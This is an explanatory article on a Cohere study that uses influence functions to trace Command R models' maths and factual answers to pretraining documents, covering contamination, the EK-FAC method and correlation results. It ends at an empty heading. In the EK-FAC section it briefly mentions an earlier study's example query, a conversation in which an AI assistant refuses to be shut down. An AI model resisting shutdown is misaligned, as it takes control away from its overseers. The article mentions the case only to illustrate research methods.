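# The Cohere study attributing mathematical reasoning to procedural knowledge in pretraining data

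## The study and the question it asked

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated which training texts most influenced the answers of two Cohere language models. For simple maths problems, the most influential texts often showed how to solve problems of that kind and rarely contained the answers. Answers appeared much more often in the most influential texts for factual questions.

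A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which the developer runs an enormous body of text, the pretraining corpus, through the model in batches. After each batch, the developer adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) so that it gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, often requests paired with good replies, so that it follows instructions instead of just continuing whatever text it receives.

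A language model that can work out (7 − 4) * 7 learned to do so from text, not from programmed rules for arithmetic. The study investigated what kind of text it learned from.

### Why test scores could not settle the matter

Developers have long checked whether a model has learned something general by testing it on questions held back from training. A model that does well on questions it has never seen cannot be reciting answers. This check is unreliable when the training data runs to trillions of tokens, much of it from the web, because nobody can be sure the test questions are absent. Researchers call the presence of test questions in training data contamination.

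*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways test questions get into training data. Developers scrape the benchmark's own files along with the rest of the web. Bloggers and teachers post the problems with worked solutions. Fine-tuning sets contain questions modelled on the benchmark, and some practitioners add test items on purpose to climb a leaderboard. Searching the corpus for the exact wording does not catch all of this. Ruis and colleagues cite 2023 work by Shuo Yang and others, who found that rephrased test questions can get past software that matches strings of words and still affect scores.

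Contamination can raise a benchmark score substantially. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks. It averaged 53.27% on those benchmarks, against 42.47% for the same model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples. On the 2025 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the score rose from 21.67% to 40%, but it did not change on those from AMC, an easier competition. The researchers contaminated the model deliberately, during fine-tuning, so their figures don't show how large the effect usually is.

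There is also evidence of contamination that is not known to be deliberate. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models by giving them only the first part of each question in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and letting them continue. Given 60% of each question, one model reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems; given 40%, it did so for 39.2%. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) found that this method can give false alarms, because the end of a question is sometimes easy to guess. On recent AIME problems, an exact-match test with 80% of the question showing flagged 8.6% of items, including some too new for any of the models to have seen. That rate is far below 54.6%, but the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different problem sets and cut-off points.

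A milder form of contamination is harder to rule out. A model may never have seen the test question but may have seen thousands like it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) illustrates this with GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems. A model that has seen three such questions may have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 it may answer the next one by filling in a familiar pattern, and it would get the same score.

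The problem has persisted since the study appeared. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls that coding benchmark, which the whole industry had relied on, "increasingly contaminated" and recommends a replacement.

Ruis and colleagues wrote their own easy questions, had the models answer them, and examined the pretraining text that influenced the answers. They did not try to clean up a benchmark or measure how contaminated one was. In their discussion, they acknowledged that a model can overfit to test data that appears often enough in training, and that it may well be recalling answers in such cases.

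### Retrieval or a general strategy

The study describes two extremes of how a model might answer a reasoning question. At one, a model that seems to reason is retrieving the answer, or the steps towards it, from what it stored in training. The few documents that contain those steps should then contribute a great deal to the output, and most others next to nothing. At the other extreme, the model draws on a broad range of documents that are more abstractly related to the question. Each document should then contribute a little, and about equally to many different questions. The study proposes that generalisable reasoning should look like this second case.

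A model could answer maths questions by retrieving individual steps, without having memorised whole questions. A slope question in the study uses four numbers between 0 and 100, which allows roughly a hundred million combinations, too many for any corpus to cover. But there are only 441 ways to add two numbers between 0 and 20, and a large corpus could easily contain every one of those sums many times. A model could memorise them all, look up each one it needs and combine the results. In a web post about the work, Ruis and colleagues call this "not unthinkable" for such simple arithmetic, even if it would be a poor strategy for a subject with so much structure.

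One supporter of the idea was Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist and prominent sceptic about machine reasoning. He described language models as approximate retrievers in a December 2023 post that *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) cites. Ruis writes in the web post that she also began the project believing the models might be relying on answers they had already seen. She expected to uncover contamination and was surprised by the result.

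The second strategy uses "procedural knowledge," which in the study means information on how to solve a kind of problem, whether the text gives it as a description, a formula, code or a worked example with different numbers.

This framing affects how much the results can show in two ways. The authors describe the extremes as ends of a spectrum, so a model could sit anywhere between them or use both strategies at once. Each extreme also combines several predictions, about whether the answer is in the influential documents, how heavily the model relies on any one document, and whether the same documents help with many questions. The evidence on these predictions may not all favor the same extreme.

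The study used factual questions to establish what retrieval looks like, because a model with no search tool can only name the tallest mountain in the world by recalling it. It then compared the pattern of influence behind those answers with the pattern behind the maths answers.

### The authors, the models and the dates

Cohere sells language models and search tools to businesses and also runs a research lab. Ruis did the work while at Cohere, though the paper lists her affiliation as the AI Centre at University College London (UCL). Five of her nine co-authors were at Cohere (Maximilian Mozes, Siddhartha Rao Kamalakara, Dwarak Talupuru, Acyr Locatelli and Max Bartolo) and three were at UCL (Robert Kirk, Tim Rocktäschel and Edward Grefenstette). The ninth, Juhan Bae of the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, had co-written the 2023 work led by Roger Grosse that made the study's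 method workable on large models.

Ruis and colleagues posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 19 November 2024 and revised it on 6 March 2025. They presented it as a poster on 25 April 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences.

Both models belong to Cohere's Command R series. One has 7 billion parameters ("the 7B") and the other has 35 billion ("the 35B"). The study uses this pair because Cohere trained them on the same data, so any difference in what influenced them cannot come from the data. For each model, the study uses the fine-tuned version to write the answers, because it follows instructions much better, and the version straight out of pretraining for the calculations on the training documents. It leaves out the influence of the fine-tuning data because earlier research found that fine-tuning mostly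 enhances abilities the model already has.

### The questions

A query in the study is a prompt together with the completion a model gave to it. Each model had 100 queries, of which 40 were factual, 40 were reasoning and 20 were controls. The number is small because the researchers had enough compute to go through the training documents only once, so they had to hold the data for every query in memory at the same time. They put the limit for the main set at about 80 queries.

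| Kind of query | Model and number | Example question | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40 for each model, 16 of them shared | The tallest mountain in the world, and its height | Mount Everest, 29,029 feet (7B) |
| Two-step arithmetic | 20, 7B only | (7 − 4) * 7 | 7 − 4 = 3, then 3 * 7 = 21 |
| Slope of a line | the same 20 for both | The line through (93, 28) and (74, 47) | Differences of −19 and 19, then a slope of −1 (7B) |
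| Linear equation | 20, 35B only | 5x + 21 = 91 | 5x = 70, so x = 14 |
| Factual control | 10 for each model | The tallest mountain on the planet Zog, after a statement that it is Wirtu, at 29,029 feet | Wirtu, 29,029 feet (7B) |
| Reasoning control | 10 for each model | The slope of a line, after a statement that it is −22 | −22 (7B) |

To choose the maths tasks, the researchers tested each model on 100 questions of a given type, asking it to think step by step, and kept the type only if the model got at least 80% right. They restricted the questions to help the models reach that accuracy. Arithmetic questions used numbers from 0 to 20 and always had positive answers. Slope questions used coordinates from 0 to 100 and could have negative answers. Linear equations needed the most restrictions. They used numbers from 0 to 100, had positive solutions, and always called the unknown x, because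 the 35B model could not maintain the required accuracy with y or z. No question had a fraction as its answer.

The 80% rule limits the study to tasks the models did fairly reliably, which makes sense if the aim is to learn how they do them. It also limits the results to school-level maths in a narrow range of numbers, so they cannot explain why models fail at harder problems. The 35B model had trouble with variables other than x, so its score may overstate how well it could solve linear equations.

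The rule applied to types of question, not single answers, so the reasoning set contains wrong answers and some odd working. In the slope example in the table, the 7B model found the right ratio, 19 over −19, which equals the correct answer, −1. It then unnecessarily multiplied by −1 to reverse the direction of the line, which should have changed the answer to 1, but it still wrote −1. On another slope question, which the web post reproduces, both models got the sign wrong. The researchers scored the whole completion, including the working, so they traced the text the models actually produced back to the corpus, errors included.

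The researchers picked the factual questions differently. For each model, they chose 20 that it got right and 20 that it got wrong, so that they could compare successful recall with failed recall. As a result, the two models' question sets differed in difficulty. For example, the 7B model was asked to name the tallest mountain in the world, while the 35B model was asked for the year the Beinecke Library opened. Comparisons between the two models on factual questions are therefore shaky outside the 16 questions they share.

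Slope questions all mention lines and slopes, contain numbers, and end with the same instruction to think step by step. If the same documents influenced all of them, that resemblance alone might be the cause. To test for this, the study uses control queries that look like real questions but state their own answers, so the model only has to copy the answer from the prompt. A pattern that appears for the real slope questions but not for the controls cannot come from shared vocabulary alone.

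The controls are imperfect. When a prompt gave a line's slope as −22 and asked for the slope, the 7B model's completion included some of the procedure, dividing the change in y by the change in x, before repeating −22. If anything, this flaw should work against the study's hypothesis, because it makes the control more like a real reasoning question and so narrows the gap the study was looking for.

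### The documents

The study used a sample of 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, from Cohere's private pretraining corpus. Ranking the whole corpus was impractical because the method requires two forward and backward passes through the model for every document-query pair. By the study's estimate, ranking all the pretraining data for a single query would take about as much compute as pretraining the model.

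In this study, a document is a piece of text 512 tokens long, which may be only part of a web page or source file. The authors chose that length because they intended to read the influential documents, and longer ones tend to cover several topics.

The researchers sampled the training data in the order the models had seen it, picking six examples at random from each batch. The sample therefore has roughly the same mix of sources as the full corpus, including code, encyclopedia articles and web pages, and represents early and late batches equally. For each of the 200 queries, they then ranked all 5 million documents from the one that most raised the estimated probability of the completion to the one that most lowered it, which produced a billion scores in all.

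A random sample of the corpus will include some text of any common kind, such as explanations of how to find a slope, even if it misses any given page. But it is likely to miss text that occurs only a few times in the whole corpus. If the models had relied on a handful of rare documents for their maths, most of those documents would probably not have been among the 5 million sampled.

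## How the influence of a training document was estimated

The direct way to measure one document's contribution to an answer is to train the model with and without the document and compare the probabilities that the two versions assign to the answer. Doing this for 5 million documents and a model with billions of parameters would take too much computation. Ruis and colleagues instead used influence functions, which estimate the result from the trained model without retraining it. Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in 1974 to study how much a single observation can change a statistical estimate, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

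### From retraining to a formula

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, set out the version of the method that the Cohere study uses. Suppose the corpus has N documents, x₁, x₂ and so on, and let θ (theta) stand for the model's parameters, one very long list of numbers. The loss L(x, θ) is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to the text of document x, so a low loss means a good prediction. In an idealised version of training, the developer finds θ₀, the parameters with the lowest average loss:

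θ₀ = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ L(xᵢ, θ)

The symbol Σᵢ means a sum over all N documents. Now give one document, xₘ, a little extra weight, ε (epsilon). The best parameters become a function of ε, called the response function:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ L(xᵢ, θ) + ε L(xₘ, θ)

Every document already has a weight of 1/N, so setting ε to 1/N is equivalent to adding a second copy of xₘ, and setting it to −1/N is equivalent to deleting xₘ. All the documents in the Cohere sample were already in the corpus, so a score for "adding" one of them estimates the effect of a second copy.

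Computing θ(ε) exactly would require retraining the model. A first-order Taylor approximation avoids this by calculating how fast the parameters change at ε = 0 and assuming that this rate stays constant as ε increases.

At θ₀ the average loss is at its minimum, so its slope is zero in every direction. The extra weight on xₘ adds a pull, which is ε times the gradient ∇L(xₘ, θ₀), the list of slopes of that document's loss with respect to each parameter. The parameters shift until the average loss has risen steeply enough to balance the pull. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of the average loss, which the Hessian, H, records. H is a square table with a second derivative for every pair of parameters. Balancing the two forces gives:

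H (dθ/dε) = −∇L(xₘ, θ₀), and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(xₘ, θ₀)

dθ/dε is the rate at which the parameters change with ε, and H⁻¹ is the inverse of H, the table that undoes multiplication by H. If the corpus as a whole tightly constrains a combination of parameters, the curvature is high and a single document hardly moves that combination. The same pull moves a loosely constrained combination much further.

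The study needed the effect on an answer, not on the parameters. Let f(θ) be the log-probability that the model gives to a completion after its prompt. By the chain rule, the effect on f is the effect on the parameters multiplied by the slope of f:

Influence of xₘ on f = −∇f(θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(xₘ, θ₀)

The raised T means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Multiplying the result by 1/N gives the estimated change in log-probability from one extra copy of the document.

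A simple example is a model with one parameter, θ, fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 with the loss ½(x − θ)². The best θ is the mean, 3. The second derivative of the loss is 1, so H is 1. The gradient for the number 6 is θ − x = 3 − 6 = −3, so its influence on θ is +3. An extra copy of the 6 has a weight of ¼, so the formula predicts a new mean of 3 + ¾ = 3.75. The exact mean of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 6 is 3.6.

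The formula overshoots because it is linear, while the effect of the extra 6 shrinks as the mean gets closer to 6. This error falls quickly as the data grow. With a thousand copies of each of the four numbers, the predicted and exact means after adding one more 6 agree to six decimal places. The linear approximation itself is therefore a minor concern for a pretraining corpus.

If θ is the centre of a bell curve, a query can be added to the example by asking for the probability of a new number, 5. Its log-probability is −½(5 − θ)² plus a constant, with a slope of 2 at θ = 3. The influence of the 6 on this query is 2 × 3 = 6, and a quarter of that, 1.5, is the predicted rise in log-probability (the exact rise is 1.02). For a query about the number 1, the slope is −2, so the same extra 6 has a negative influence. In the Cohere study, documents at the bottom of a ranking likewise pull the parameters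 in a direction that makes the completion less likely.

### What a score means

In their web post, Ruis and colleagues say that a score of 1 means the completion's log-probability would rise by 1 if the document were in the training set and the model were retrained. The paper's formula, however, omits the factor 1/N, so it gives a rate of change per unit of weight, where one unit is the weight of the entire corpus. Because the factor is the same for every document, omitting it does not affect rankings or comparisons between queries on the same model, but it makes a score's absolute size hard to interpret.

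The researchers then divided each score by the completion's nats, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so that they could compare long completions with short ones. For the parts of the study where they read the documents, they also divided each score by the size of the document's gradient and ranked the documents again to filter out noise. The study's correlations are therefore based on slightly different rankings from its descriptions of what the top documents contain.

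The derivation also assumes that training has found the one best set of parameters, which is never true of a large language model. Grosse and colleagues point out that many different settings of the parameters fit the data equally well, so there may be no single θ₀, and H may have no inverse. They also note that developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and away from a minimum some curvatures can be negative, which would make the formula move parameters the wrong way.

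Their remedy comes from earlier work led by Juhan Bae, who is also a co-author of the Cohere study. It replaces the response function with another one, the proximal Bregman response function. Start from the finished parameters, however incomplete the training was. Put extra weight on document xₘ and let the parameters move, but add a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the rest of the training data and another for moving the parameters far from where they are. This problem always has a well-defined answer, and the formula for it looks almost the same:

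Influence of xₘ on f = −∇f(θ₀)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(xₘ, θ₀)

Now θ₀ stands for the finished parameters. G, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, is the curvature the loss would have if the network's outputs changed linearly with its parameters, and it is never negative. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The damping term λ (lambda) adds a little curvature in every direction so that very flat directions don't produce enormous shifts. Ruis and colleagues used a damping factor of 0.1 for both models.

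The new formula estimates how a finished model would change if one document were given slightly more weight while the model stayed close to its present state, rather than the effect of retraining it. The web post and the body of the paper both describe the scores as estimates of the effect of retraining, though the paper mentions this "proximal" version in a footnote.

### Making the calculation possible with EK-FAC

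For a model with 7 billion parameters, G would have 49 quintillion entries. Grosse and colleagues avoided computing it by using eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC).

EK-FAC uses the structure of a feed-forward layer, which multiplies a list of inputs by a table of weights to produce a list of outputs. The gradient for any one weight is the input that feeds into it times the gradient at the output it feeds. Curvature depends on averages of products of these gradients. If the inputs are statistically independent of the output gradients, the two can be averaged separately, giving one table for the inputs, A, and one for the output gradients, S. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs has 64 million weights, so its full curvature table would have about 4 quadrillion entries. Table A has 16 million entries and table S has 256 million, and inverting these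 two is enough to invert the full table.

The method described so far is called K-FAC. EK-FAC makes it more accurate by correcting the eigenvalues. The eigenvectors of a curvature table are directions, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. K-FAC calculates the curvature along each direction of the layer by multiplying one eigenvalue of A by one of S. EK-FAC keeps the same directions but measures the curvature along each one from data. Damping then only requires adding λ to every measured value.

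The researchers also save computation by multiplying each query's gradient by the inverse curvature once, then taking the dot product of the result with each document's gradient. This avoids applying the inverse to the gradients of all 5 million documents.

Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against the proximal response function and found it about as accurate as LiSSA, an older iterative method, but orders of magnitude faster. This speed let them study models of up to 52 billion parameters, when the largest in earlier work had 300 million. One of their queries was a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the assistant's reply but had little to do with its meaning. One of them was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the 52-billion-parameter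 model, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which a crew member suspects that the ship's computer, Hal, is lonely. Ruis and colleagues built on the finding that, in larger models, influential text can be related to a completion more by its ideas than by its wording.

For the Cohere models, the researchers estimated the curvature from 100,000 documents spread evenly through pretraining. The estimate took about 70 billion numbers for the 7B model and about 320 billion for the 35B. Most of the computation still went into the document gradients.

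### The approximations

Both models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers, where information moves from one token to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The scores cover only the feed-forward parameters, because EK-FAC is not properly defined for attention, although according to an appendix the calculation did include the dense layers inside the attention layers. If a document taught the model which earlier numbers to use in a sum, and the model stored this in its attention parameters, the score would miss much of that effect. Ruis and colleagues note that earlier research located some forms of reasoning in attention, and they leave studying the connection to future work.

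The method also treats the layers as independent, so it ignores how a change in one layer can offset a change in another. Within each layer, the researchers cut the curvature tables into blocks along the diagonal, two for the 7B model and four for the 35B model, and set everything outside the blocks to zero. Each query gradient has as many numbers as the feed-forward layers have parameters, and a hundred of them would not fit in memory, so the researchers stored low-rank versions that keep only the strongest patterns.

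The last approximation is the use of two versions of each model in a formula that has only one set of parameters, θ₀. The study took the document gradients and the curvature from the base models (the versions straight out of pretraining) and the query gradients from the fine-tuned ones. This works if a small shift in the base model's parameters would carry through fine-tuning unchanged, which the researchers assume, citing later work by Bae and others. Grosse and colleagues also included an example completion written by a fine-tuned assistant, but they calculated influence only with pretrained models.

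The researchers checked some of these steps on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text from the Wikitext-2 dataset. They scored 4,656 training examples against 32 queries, first with the fuller method and then with the extra approximations. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.96 with compressed query gradients, 0.95 when they also split the curvature tables into two blocks, and 0.93 with four blocks. Cohere has not released its code, but on the same model its scores had an average correlation of 0.993 with those from a public implementation. On average, 46.7 of the top 50 documents were the same in both.

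These figures are good evidence that the code is correct and that the blocks and the compression do little harm at that size. But the fuller method also covers only feed-forward layers and treats the layers as independent, so the correlations do not measure the effect of those two choices. The checks used a single fine-tuned model, so they did not test the mixture of base and fine-tuned parameters. The 7B model is also more than fifty times the size of the GPT-2 model used in the checks.

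### The retraining tests

Ruis and colleagues also tested the scores against retraining, partly to learn whether documents that raise the log-probability of an answer also make a model more accurate. Influence functions can't show this directly because they work only on quantities that change smoothly, such as log-probability.

In each test, the researchers fine-tuned a model on a dataset and measured it on 50 validation questions. They scored every fine-tuning example by its influence on those questions, removed the highest-scoring examples, and fine-tuned the original model again on the rest, five times with different random seeds. They did the same after removing examples at random, and again after removing the examples picked by TracIn. As used here, TracIn multiplies the two gradients together without correcting for curvature, so comparing it with EK-FAC shows whether the curvature correction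 is worth the extra computation.

The first test used GPT-2 on Wikitext-2 and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. After the researchers removed 50 examples, perplexity was 22.09 when the examples were chosen at random, 22.16 when chosen by TracIn and 22.49 when chosen by EK-FAC. With 300 removed, it was 22.15, 22.45 and 23.05. The differences are small but consistent, and far larger than the variation between runs.

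In a companion test, EK-FAC also lowered perplexity the most, but the paper's descriptions of that test conflict. According to the text, the researchers removed the most negatively influential examples, but according to a figure caption, they kept the most influential ones. When examples were chosen at random, perplexity fell from 27.40 to 24.85 as the number of examples rose from 50 to 300, which makes more sense if those examples were kept.

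The other two tests measured accuracy. DROP is a reading-comprehension dataset whose questions often need counting, addition or subtraction, and RACE consists of multiple-choice reading questions. The researchers fine-tuned a Cohere 7B model on 8,000 examples from DROP and 10,000 from RACE. The figure captions label the model Command 2, so it does not appear to be either of the Command R models in the main study.

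| Dataset | Examples removed | Accuracy, random removal | Accuracy, TracIn | Accuracy, EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 500 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| DROP | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| DROP | 1,500 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| DROP | 2,000 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| RACE | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| RACE | 1,500 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| RACE | 2,000 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| RACE | 2,500 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

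On DROP, the EK-FAC scores clearly identified examples that mattered. Removing 2,000 of them lowered accuracy to 0.38, compared with 0.57 after removing 2,000 random ones. The advantage over TracIn, which lowered accuracy to 0.43, is much less certain. With 50 questions, that gap is only two or three questions, about as much as results varied from run to run. With 1,000 examples removed, TracIn did just as well. The RACE effects are smaller, and two of the four differences from random removal met only a loose standard of significance (p below 0.1). Ruis and colleagues suggest that the gap over TracIn is narrow because they fine-tuned for only one pass through the data, and curvature matters more over longer training. They also warn that influence functions estimate the effect of removing one document, while their tests removed hundreds or thousands at once.

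All four tests removed fine-tuning data, whereas the main study ranked pretraining data. In the DROP test, the model had already learned to read, the examples were of the same kind as the test questions, and the researchers could remove a quarter of the training set. In the main study, the documents were general text from a vast corpus, and the model had seen them at different points in a long training run that started from scratch. The tests make it plausible that the method also works on pretraining data, but do not show it. Ruis and colleagues proposed repeating the experiment on a subset of pretraining data for a 7B model, and called it "incredibly computationally expensive".

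### Whether such scores predict retraining

Before the Cohere study began, several groups had found influence functions inaccurate for modern neural networks. Defenders of the method cite Bae's earlier work, which traced the gap between influence scores and actual retraining to five sources. According to *Importance of training data points*, a Bau Lab course page, three of these sources account for most of the error, and they disappear if the scores are compared with the proximal response function instead. The other two are orders of magnitude smaller. On this view, influence scores estimate the proximal response function well, and critics should not have tested them against retraining.

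This gives the scores a meaning, but the proximal response may not be what people studying reasoning want to measure. Grosse and colleagues say they do not address how well it captures the training phenomena they care about, and they expect it to miss the formation of complex circuits and large-scale reorganisations of what a model has learned. Learning arithmetic could well involve such changes. If it does, a document that helped build the procedure early in pretraining might score close to zero, because the calculation considers only small changes to the finished model.

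Recent work also questions the retraining target. *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* (2025) cites findings that influence functions are unstable in neural networks, and argues that they overlook the order in which a model sees its data. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) summarises two further problems. Training the same model again with different random choices changes its behaviour, which makes the true effect of a single document hard to determine. Removing documents one at a time can also miss their combined effect. If a thousand pages state the same fact, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, even though the model depends on them collectively. Simple calculations such as 3 * 7 = 21 probably occur very often in a large corpus, so this could matter for the arithmetic questions in the Cohere study.

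The best evidence for the method comes from a test on pretraining itself, though with tiny models. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained five models of 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they used EK-FAC to rank the sentences by how much they supported the models' preference for grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones. They set aside sentences that contained the phenomenon itself, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and trained new models from scratch. For every phenomenon and all five models, accuracy on held-out sentences fell further than it did after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points, ranging from 3.2 to 44.4.

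Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on other phenomena by a median of 0.3 points, so the selected sentences were not simply ones that help a model in general.

Dai and colleagues accept that the scores approximate the proximal response and do not directly predict the effects of retraining. Their result suggests that in practice the scores can still identify groups of pretraining sentences that matter, but it does not validate the position of any single document in a ranking. They also averaged the scores for each phenomenon over hundreds of sentence pairs, while each Cohere ranking is based on one completion.

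Sindlinger and colleagues found more mixed results. They list the Cohere study among those that never explicitly checked whether highly ranked documents had properties relevant to the model's behaviour. For their own check, they removed every sentence containing a given grammatical construction or fact from the training data. They trained small GPT-2-type models with and without those sentences, and kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. Then they checked whether influence functions ranked the relevant sentences highly.

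On average they did, but the share of relevant sentences in the top ten varied widely, from up to 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars" to at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself". Many of the other sentences were still somewhat related to the construction. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three methods compared, and the researchers left out the eigenvalue correction because it had not clearly improved their results.

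Facts were harder to trace to training sentences. At best, 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, or 26% for models trained on Wikipedia. With K-FAC on the Wikipedia models, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one half, such as Paris without France. The models were small, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each one only once, so the percentages may not apply to a 35-billion-parameter model. Removing the sentences about a fact from the training data often failed to remove the fact from the model, leaving only 52 usable facts in one corpus and 261 in the other.

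Part of the difficulty with facts may come from what influence measures. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) compared a related method, TrackStar, with BM25, an ordinary keyword search. BM25 was better at finding passages that state a given fact, with 77% of them in its top ten results against 50% for TrackStar. Chang and colleagues then trained the model for one extra step on the passages each method had found. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.90% on average, and BM25's by 0.41%. One extra step is more like slightly adjusting a finished model than retraining it, so this result supports the defenders' account of what the scores measure. It also means that the text that most strengthens a fact in a model often doesn't state that fact.

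If influence functions trace some kinds of knowledge more reliably than others, part of any difference between the Cohere study's factual and maths questions could come from the method rather than the models.

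## Whether the same documents influenced similar questions

In the study's first experiment, Ruis and colleagues compared documents' influence scores for pairs of queries, such as two slope questions, to see whether the documents that helped a model with one also helped it with the other. The result is their main evidence that the models draw on procedural knowledge.

### The comparison

Each query has a list of 5 million scores, one for each document in the sample. For every pair of the 100 queries they had for each model, the researchers calculated Pearson's correlation between the two lists. This is found by subtracting each list's average from its scores, multiplying the lists together entry by entry, averaging the products and dividing by both standard deviations. The result lies between −1 and 1. It is close to 1 if the documents that score high on one query also score high on the other,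 and close to 0 if a document's score on one query doesn't help predict its score on the other. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one list that the other accounts for, which is 81% for a correlation of 0.9 and 9% for 0.3.

Two slope questions require the same steps on different numbers. A document containing the calculation 44 / 4 = 11 would help with a question that needs that step but do little for most other slope questions. A document explaining how to find a slope would help with all of them. If the models relied mainly on memorised steps, the lists of influential documents for two slope questions should have little in common. If they relied mainly on explanations and worked examples, the lists should be similar. Factual questions serve as the comparison, because knowing the height of Everest doesn't help name the capital of Belgium.

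This inference works only if the procedure is the main thing two slope questions share. But they also have almost the same wording, and a model often lays out its answers to them in the same way. Each score covers the whole completion, so a document that makes the model more likely to use a stock sentence will score high on every completion that contains it.

The factual questions don't have this uniformity. They range from mountains to Shakespeare, and the set has no group of 20 questions from a single template, such as the capitals of 20 countries. The gap between factual and reasoning questions could therefore be partly due to the factual questions being more varied.

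### Which tasks showed it

The correlations within a task varied widely, so Ruis and colleagues set a threshold for each task, equal to the highest correlation between any query in the task and any query outside it. They then counted the pairs within the task that exceeded the threshold. For the 35B model's slope questions, the threshold was 0.30. A set of 20 queries has 190 pairs, and the 40 factual queries have 780.

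| Queries | Pairs above the bar | Share of pairs | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes, 35B | 138 of 190 | 73% | 0.96 |
| Slopes, 7B | 120 of 190 | 63% | 0.88 |
| Two-step arithmetic, 7B | 84 of 190 | 44% | 0.96 |
| Linear equations, 35B | 34 of 190 | 18% | 0.95 |
| Factual, 7B | 5 of 780 | 0.6% | 0.63 |
| Factual, 35B | 0 of 780 | 0% | Below the bar |

The bar is demanding because it can be the highest of 1,600 correlations between a task's 20 queries and the 80 queries outside it. However, the paper is inconsistent about which outside queries count. It refers in different places to all queries from outside the task, to queries that involve no reasoning, and to the controls.

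The average correlation was also higher for reasoning questions of the same type than for factual questions. Pairs of slope questions averaged 0.32 on the 7B model, and pairs of linear equation questions averaged 0.16 on the 35B. Factual questions averaged 0.06 on the 7B model and 0.03 on the 35B.

The control queries, which resemble real questions but state their own answers, also had low averages. Pairs of reasoning controls averaged 0.06 on the 7B model and 0.10 on the 35B. The highest value for a single pair was 0.38. One question in that pair states that there are 21 kids in a bus and asks how many there are, the other is about 132 marbles in a jar, and neither requires a calculation.

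Few of the correlations for linear equations exceed the highest control correlations. The authors concede that superficial features mainly explain the correlations for this task, so they claim the effect in "3 of the 4 cases" when summarizing their findings. They link the exception to the 35B model's weaker grasp of linear equations.

That explanation leaves open how the 35B model still got at least 80% of the linear equations right under the restrictions the researchers had set. Either it solved most of them without a shared procedure, or it had one and the test missed it. The study also gives no criterion for counting 44% of pairs as a success for arithmetic but 18% as too few for linear equations.

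There was little correlation between tasks either. On the 35B model, no slope question had a correlation above 0.30 with any other kind of query, even though finding a slope and solving an equation like 5x + 21 = 91 both take subtraction and division. In their web post, Ruis and colleagues say they found no evidence that the models generalise from one type of reasoning to a similar one. What the slope questions share seems to come from the task as a whole, including its wording and layout, more than from the operations it uses.

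### Why the p-values say little

The paper calls the correlations within reasoning tasks strongly significant, with p-values below 4 × 10⁻⁸. A p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true correlation were zero. With 5 million documents, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.00045 (1/√n, where n is the number of documents). A correlation of 0.0025, five and a half times as large, is enough for a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁸. A correlation of that size would mean that one query's scores accounted for about 0.0006% of the variation in the other's.

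Ruis and colleagues also report a "strongly significant absence of correlation" for most pairs of factual queries, with p-values around 0.004. A small p-value is evidence against a correlation of zero, so it cannot show that a correlation is absent. The factual correlations with those p-values are still negligible, because in a sample of this size a p-value of 0.004 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.0013.

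The large number of documents also makes it easy to overlook how few questions there were. Each task has 20 queries from one template, and the 190 pairs all come from those 20 queries. The important uncertainty is whether slope questions with different wording would behave the same way, and adding more documents would not reduce it.

### Procedure or formatting

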